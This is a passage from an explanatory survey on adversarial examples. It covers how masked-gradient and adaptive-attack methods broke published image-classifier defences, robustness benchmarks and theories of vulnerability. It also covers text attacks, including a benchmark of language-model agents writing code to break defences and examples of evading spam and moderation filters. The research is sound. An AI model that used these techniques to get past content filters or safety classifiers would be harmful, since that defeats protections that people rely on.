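The same method defeats many purification defences. If a step such as JPEG compression leaves the image almost unchanged, the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Averaging reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% for a defence that randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible".

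The study covered nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all those of this kind accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in these tests.

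Gradient masking often leaves signs in a defence's test results. Without masking, a many-step attack should do better than a one-step attack, and a white-box attack better than a black-box one. The attack's success rate should rise as the permitted change grows and reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in its original paper, where a black-box attack using images computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

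### Adaptive attacks

A defence can also pass all these checks and still be weak. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own finished defence, using attacks designed for it. They consider tests against attackers unaware of the defence to be of very limited use. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, which remains unproven however many attacks fail.

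Researchers largely accepted this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, and almost all of these defences had already been tested this way. They circumvented all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended baseline model.

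One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

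*The Odds are Odd* proposed detecting attacks by adding noise to each image and rejecting those whose logits changed unusually. The method relied on existing attacks leaving images either very close to the decision boundary or with suspiciously high confidence. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. To evade it, Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacked images, although it still rejected some ordinary ones.

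One defence based on generative models used so much randomness that it misclassified the same unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could fool it by submitting that image repeatedly.

Some of the original tests had failed because researchers reused an adaptive attack made for an earlier defence, and others because researchers maximised a loss that could be high without causing an error. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. But they chose them before knowing whether the attacks would work, and they reported every case. In all but one case, the defence's designers agreed that the attack worked.

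### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, the leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists the defences that remain after such failures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with that of ordinary models. The leaderboard has four tracks, each defined by a dataset and a perturbation limit. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

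| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Most robust model: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The best CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit is far more robust than the 2017 network, but AutoAttack still makes it misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The ImageNet figures are better than those for CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet attacker may change each pixel value only half as much. The means include many old models, so they are a poor guide to the current state of the art.

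Bunzel estimated how much clean accuracy robust models lose by comparing each one with an ordinarily trained model. For about half of them, no published figure existed for the same architecture, so he used a similar one. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first for all matched models and then for exact matches only.

| Track | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
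| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.59 (96 models) | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.50 (20 models) | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.47 (38 models) | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 (30 models) | 8.52 (30 models) |

Comparisons between models with exactly matching architectures are the better evidence, especially on CIFAR-100, where using similar architectures exaggerates the loss of clean accuracy. Even the figures from exact matches are rough, because the ordinary models' accuracies come from different papers and training methods. About a quarter of the robust models in the first and third tracks had extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the loss look smaller. Researchers disagree about whether, in theory, some loss is unavoidable.

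Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include later work. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit. This is 0.3 points below the best leaderboard model, but their model's clean accuracy is about two points higher, at 95.76%.

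### More data, larger networks and longer training

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 has come from scale. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate millions more with diffusion models, a type of image generator. Wu and colleagues measured how much this helps a vision transformer, a network design that needs a lot of data. Trained on the original images alone, it had an accuracy of 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine in ten training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

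They then varied network size and training length. The smaller network had a robust accuracy of 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, a larger one had 72.17%, and the smaller one trained three times as long had 72.52%. The 74.97% result required the larger network and 10,000 epochs.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out where this leads. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss:

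L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants, though B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

According to the fitted formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had. With the same training budget, a network less than a third of its size reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about a percentage point higher. The study's largest model, trained on 500 million images, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time.

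The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. The exact figure is very uncertain, because the largest training runs behind this estimate used only about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, billions of times fewer. But even if it is far too high, more computation alone would be an impractical way to close the gap.

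Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, and on average they got only about 64% right. If people labelled all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some of these clearly showed a different one. Without these 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

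This weakens a basic assumption of the ℓp threat model, that a change of at most 8/255 does not alter the correct label. The assumption seems safe for attacks on ordinary networks, which need only tiny, meaningless changes. An attack on a robust network may have to draw part of another object, and a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do so in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Three testers from the same team are too few to establish human accuracy as exactly 90%, but the altered images show that a perfect score is not a sensible goal.

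Scale also helps networks without adversarial training, at least against visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on images with added geometric patterns, inserted objects, noise and changes of artistic style. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate about 13 points lower. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. None of the attacks used gradients, so the results are only weak evidence about robustness within an ℓp ball.

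### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully fitted to its defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents built on large language models could do this work. The agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to write a program that produces successful adversarial images.

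The benchmark has 75 defence implementations, according to an earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 24 come from a Google self-study course and have short, clear code. The other 51 are research code. To find them, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these papers. Most of the other failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions, which suggests that many published defences are hard to check.

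In the final version of July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on research code. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, and the newer Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Those models are now well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

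Breaking a defence on the benchmark does not always refute the published version, because the team may have run the defence with poor settings. Some of the defences had been broken in earlier papers that the language models could have seen in training. This probably did not inflate the results of the earlier tests much, since agents given the relevant attack paper did hardly any better.

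## Why classifiers have adversarial examples

A theory of adversarial examples has to explain why nearly all image networks have them, why the same altered image often fools networks of different designs, and why adversarial training reduces the problem but usually lowers clean accuracy. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, more than one of which can be true: small effects that add up across thousands of inputs, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of training data, and features that predict the label but that people do not use.

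### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so tiny changes to many pixels add up as in the dog-and-cat example. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, but this also makes the networks vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of the fast gradient sign method as evidence. They also found that radial basis function networks, which are strongly nonlinear, were less vulnerable.

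The linear explanation is wrong if taken literally. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that the line between them crosses many regions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

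Small effects can add up even if a classifier isn't exactly linear, as long as many small changes push the loss in the same direction. But this does not explain why training makes a network depend on so many inputs that individually matter little. A classifier that depended on a few very reliable inputs would be much harder to fool with small changes.

### The geometry of high-dimensional data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, however it was trained, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They started with data on the surface of a sphere. When the sphere has many dimensions, almost all of its surface lies close to any boundary that divides it in half. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the sphere. Their theorem implies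 that at least 98.7% of the class is either misclassified or within a distance of 0.05 of a point with a different label.

Images fill a cube instead, because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 limit of ε, the share of a class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the class's highest density, compared with a density of 1 for images spread evenly over the cube. If U is 1 and ε is 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image, all but about one image in two billion are vulnerable.

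However, evenly spread images look like static, and real classes are far more concentrated. If the images in a class merely avoid the top 1% of the range for every pixel value, U is at least 25 trillion. The formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate the limit for real images, because nobody knows their true distribution.

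Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether images with more pixels are harder to defend. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, but this was because of their training. For the best possible classifier, doubling an image's width also doubles the ℓ2 change an attacker needs, and adversarially trained networks followed this pattern. CIFAR-10 images contain about as many pixel values as MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than those trained on the enlarged digits. They concluded that an image's complexity matters more than its size.

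*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images may all lie far from the boundary of their class, even if most points in the class lie close to it. A limit on every classifier would also apply to human vision, a point Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues make about a similar theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). People usually still recognise the altered images, so geometry alone cannot explain why networks fail on them.

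### Too little training data

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a training set can be large enough for high clean accuracy but too small for robustness. Their main model has two classes with opposite averages and random noise. Each example might contain 10,000 numbers. Each number would average either +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5.

Suppose a linear classifier uses a single training example as its weights. The classifier gives new examples of the same class a score of about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so it is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each input value by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times that sum, or about 10,200, which causes errors on about half of the examples. Using the average of ten training examples as the weights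 cancels much of the noise. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 3,800, and the classifier withstands the attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that one training example is enough for accuracy in this model, but that for robustness any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The model also reproduces transfer, because one perturbation per class fools every classifier trained on the same few examples.

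The result depends on the kind of data. If every number is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding its inputs, so one training example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. The step made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. A shortage of training data would produce this gap, and the later gains from millions of generated images support that explanation. Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into a part that measures accuracy, which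 requires labels, and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under attack, which does not.

More data does not always help, however. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in performance between robust and ordinary models. When Zimmerli and colleagues tested models against visible changes, the least vulnerable was a version of DINOv2, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models did nearly as well but had trained on about 155 times as much data.

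### Features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues suggest that a network relies on so many fragile patterns because they help it classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number f(x). With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards the use of any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

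To test whether adversarial changes contain useful features, they ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, such as "deer" for a photograph of a cat.
3. Use projected gradient descent to change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that the network labels it "deer". People still see a cat.
4. Put the changed image in a new training set with the label "deer".
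5. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way.
6. Measure the second network's accuracy on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong class at random for each image. In another, they assigned each original class a fixed wrong class, so that every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has photographs in nine broad classes.

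| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more striking because a network that had learned from the visible objects would label ordinary cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. The actual network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned to recognise deer from faint patterns added to pictures of cats.

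Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features by building a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. They then trained a new network on this set without any attacks. The new network had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 21.85% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Robust accuracy at the same limit was 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training, so the new network gained only part of the robustness of adversarial training.

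If different networks learn the same fragile features, an attack on one should work on others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that some of the accuracy came from robust features, because an attack can also shift these slightly towards the target class. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing. With fixed targets, it reached only 6.81%. The random-target result therefore overstates the role of fragile features, but the fixed-target result still holds.

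Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks correct. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it succeeded on the targeted network 98.6% of the time. The examples transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, accuracy on ordinary test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for images from the ordinary attack.

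Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data has no fragile features. He generated images that were all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on these images. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, although it was still robust after a single pass through the training data.

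In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing flaws such as overfitting won't eliminate them. Nakkiran's examples support the link between useful features and transfer, since the examples that taught a new network nothing also failed to fool a new network. He also objected that the definition of a fragile feature is so broad that every dataset has some.

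### Overlapping features inside the network

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its internal space. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many features that all interfere with the same target feature.

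Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

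The evidence for ResNet-18 is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, on networks with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity more accurately, as expected if these networks have less superposition. But no method exists for changing superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether it causes the vulnerability. They also interpret the relabelling experiment in terms of superposition, suggesting that the perturbations activate mixtures of useful features that overlap inside the network.

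### A model in which robustness costs accuracy

If fragile features are useful, a classifier that ignores them loses information. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) formalised this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a model with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

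Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature towards the wrong label, changing its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is still near +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only its sign has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

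No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. For any classifier, let a be the probability that it sides with the strong feature when the weak features come from the opposite class, and b the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. Without an attack, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 5% of the time, and with the attack, 95% of the time. This gives

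clean error = 0.05a + 0.95b,
accuracy under this attack = 0.95a + 0.05b.

Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 100% clean accuracy has 0%. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

### Evidence that the cost can shrink

Real images may not resemble this model. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the closest pair of images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54/255. An attacker limited to 8/255 cannot turn either image into the other, or even change both into the same image.

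Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It gives each image the label of the nearest class. The proof does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' model, because the classes in that model overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy in robust image classifiers.

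Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 photographs. The distances are also only between images in the dataset. Some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined no longer clearly showed the original object, which suggests that other possible images from two classes can be much closer than 54/255.

Better training reduces the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to the TRADES method. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, one network's clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout still gave higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%.

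In 2026, Bunzel compared robust models with matched ordinary ones. Only two of the robust models had higher clean accuracy than their baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 percentage points, and the first was compared with a baseline of similar rather than identical architecture. Robust image models therefore don't always lose clean accuracy, but nearly all published ones still do.

### Which explanations reach text

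Some of these explanations apply to text better than others. Attackers cannot change every word by a tiny amount, but small effects can still add up in a long message, as they did when Lowd and Meek padded spam with innocent words. The geometric theorems concern volumes in a continuous space, so they do not apply directly to sequences of tokens. Schmidt and colleagues' bounds do not apply directly either, because they assume small numerical changes, but a shortage of varied training examples could plausibly make text classifiers fragile too.

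The idea of useful but fragile features fits text best, though in text people can usually read the features. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied datasets in which a classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair, and they often used words such as "nobody" and "never" to create contradictions. A classifier given only the second sentence was right 67% of the time on one dataset, SNLI, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. Such cues are also one reason why the short strings called universal triggers cause errors in many texts.

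Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, made such cues useless in a task on which BERT had reached 77% accuracy. The task requires choosing which of two statements connects a reason to a claim, and the word "not" in a statement was a strong hint to the answer. Niven and Kao added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped, so that every cue pointed equally often to both answers. BERT's accuracy then fell to about the level of guessing.

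Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited a similar weakness without changing any of the original text. They attacked models that answer questions by selecting text from a paragraph, which are not strictly classifiers. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly chose John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the added sentence did not answer the question.

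Across sixteen published models, such sentences lowered the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%. When the attack could add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%. Jia and Liang point out that image networks usually make the opposite error, reacting to changes that should not matter. These models rely on words shared with the question, so they fail to react to differences that do matter, such as a different name for the game.

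## What counts as a small change to a text

An attacker who alters an image can simply stay within a small ℓp ball around the original, because almost any image in the ball has the same correct label. Text has no equivalent rule. An attacker can count the words or characters changed, but changing even one word can turn a text into gibberish, make it look obviously altered or reverse its meaning. Researchers therefore have to state separately what a changed text must preserve, which depends on who the attacker is.

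### Between two words there is no word

Projected gradient descent can change the embedding of "good" in small steps, as it does with pixel values, but the result usually matches no token's embedding. The attacker then has to convert it back into a real word.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.0), "decent" at (0.6, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.7, −0.5), and the loss rises as both numbers fall. Lowering both numbers for "good" by 0.1 gives (0.9, −0.1). The nearest word is still "good", so converting this point back into text undoes the attack. Lowering them by 0.4 instead gives (0.6, −0.4), where the nearest word is "bad". Replacing "good" with "bad" will probably change the classifier's output, but it also changes the correct label.

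Several early attacks on text converted altered embeddings to the nearest words. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) found that these attacks tended to produce incoherent strings of words.

Malware has the same problem, because a change to the numbers that a detector receives may not correspond to any working program. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that an attack that modified malware files took an average of 45.3 seconds per adversarial example, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent on the numbers.

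### One word can reverse the label

Xu and colleagues say that a good adversarial image should fool the classifier and look like the original. For text, they add that the example should read naturally and its correct label should stay the same. An image that still looks like a panda should be labelled "panda", but inserting "not" in a review can reverse its verdict even though nearly all the words stay the same.

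Changing one word can reverse a text's meaning, which even specialists sometimes overlook. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025), a review of the field, describes attacks that swap words without changing the overall meaning, but its example changes "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A classifier that changes its output from positive to negative here is correct, because the sentiment has changed.

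Less often, a change can keep a text's meaning but alter its correct label. For example, if a classifier has to distinguish modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this.

### How many versions a sentence has

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and an attacker has 10 possible substitutes for each. Every position has 11 options, including the original word, so the sentence has 11^20 versions, or about 6.7 × 10^20. A program that tested 1,000 versions per second would need about 21 billion years to try them all.

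If the attacker may change only one to three words, the number of altered versions is

20 × 10 + 190 × 100 + 1,140 × 1,000 = 1,159,200.

There are 20 ways to choose one word, 190 ways to choose two and 1,140 ways to choose three. The same program could test all these versions in about 20 minutes. Under the same limits, a 200-word review has 1.3 billion versions, which would take about 15 days to test.

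If the program tests every version of a sentence that the list of substitutes allows and the label never changes, the classifier is proven robust on that sentence for that list. The 8/255 ball around a CIFAR-10 image contains far too many images to test this way. Yet the image is usually easier to attack, because an attacker can use one backward pass to work out how to change every pixel at once. In text, the gradient gives only a rough estimate of a swap's effect, because the old and new words' embeddings are far apart. Many versions of the sentence are also useless to the attacker, because a substitute may not fit the sentence or may clash with another substitute.

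### Four constraints

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints that researchers place on altered texts into four types. It illustrates each type with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | Requirement | Version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
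| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last version keeps the meaning, but "gonna" is first recorded in 1806, about two centuries after the sonnet. Whether a text looks suspicious depends on its setting. A sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

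People are the best judges of meaning, but the wording of the question they are asked matters. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead ask people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning, and require an average of at least 4.

### How programs approximate the constraints

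An attack may consider thousands of candidate texts, far too many for people to check. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how researchers came to rely on automatic proxies for human judgement. Earlier work mostly limited the number of edits, while later work tried to measure changes in meaning.

Edit distance is the simplest proxy. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, counted in characters or words. It measures overlap exactly but does not measure meaning. The "compares" version of Shakespeare's line is 1 character edit from the original, the "winter's" version is 4 and the garbled version is 9. The garbled version has the most edits but keeps the original meaning, while the "winter's" version changes it.

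One advantage of edit distance over measures of meaning is that it defines an exact set of texts. Morris and colleagues cite a method that calculates bounds on a network's outputs to make the network robust to every text within a certain edit distance.

To find substitutes with a similar meaning, many attacks compare word embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings learned from ordinary text place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and antonyms often do. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) give "fast" and "slow" as an example in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. "Counter-fitted" embeddings reduce this problem by pushing known synonyms together and known antonyms apart. But they still have only one vector per word for all its senses,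 so a substitute can match the wrong sense, as when one synonym attack changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

Sentence encoders account for context by converting a whole text into one vector, and the attack then compares the vectors of the original and altered texts. Similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard test. That is good for typical pairs of sentences, but an attack searches for unusual pairs and may find texts that both the classifier and the encoder misjudge.

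An encoder's similarity scores can be misleading. Xu and colleagues attacked a classifier of short Yelp reviews with HotFlip and with a version of DeepFool adapted to text. DeepFool often produced incoherent sentences, and its average word overlap with the original was only 20.1 on a scale where 100 means identical, compared with 92.6 for HotFlip. Yet the encoder's similarity scores were close, at 61.7 for DeepFool and 66.5 for HotFlip.

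Any similarity score also needs a threshold. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge altered texts and chose a minimum similarity of 0.9 for word embeddings and 0.98 for sentence vectors. One well-known attack had accepted replacement words with a similarity of 0.5.

Grammar is easier to check automatically. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, has thousands of hand-written rules for English. It has difficulty with some research datasets, where the text is all lower case and has spaces between words and punctuation. It is also little use on tweets or forum posts, which often contain errors before any attack. Nor would a grammar checker flag "winter's day", because the phrase is grammatical.

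Xu and colleagues tried a BERT-based neural network trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. They used the probability of the text under a language model instead.

Non-suspicion has no standard formula. Morris and colleagues suggest showing people a mixture of real and altered texts and asking which are which. If the judges are right only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. A classifier can replace the human judges, but it may also be easy to fool.

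### What a spammer, a troll and a student have to preserve

A spammer who alters a message still has to preserve the offer and a way to respond to it. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) designed the attacks on text-message spam filters in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* to meet this requirement. Their visible attacks left links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged and altered only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords. Of these, the misspelling attacks changed only one character in each altered word.

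These limits suit a spammer who wants to send one particular message. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this spammer from one who is content to get any message through. The second spammer has no original text to stay close to, so overlap is irrelevant. Grammar matters little to either, unless the message has to pass as one from a bank, where mistakes could arouse suspicion.

A troll who wants to get an insult past a moderation system needs the victim to understand it, but the text doesn't have to look natural. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) describes crude attacks on such systems. The most effective one removed every space and added the word "love". The result is ungrammatical and plainly altered, but people can still read the insult.

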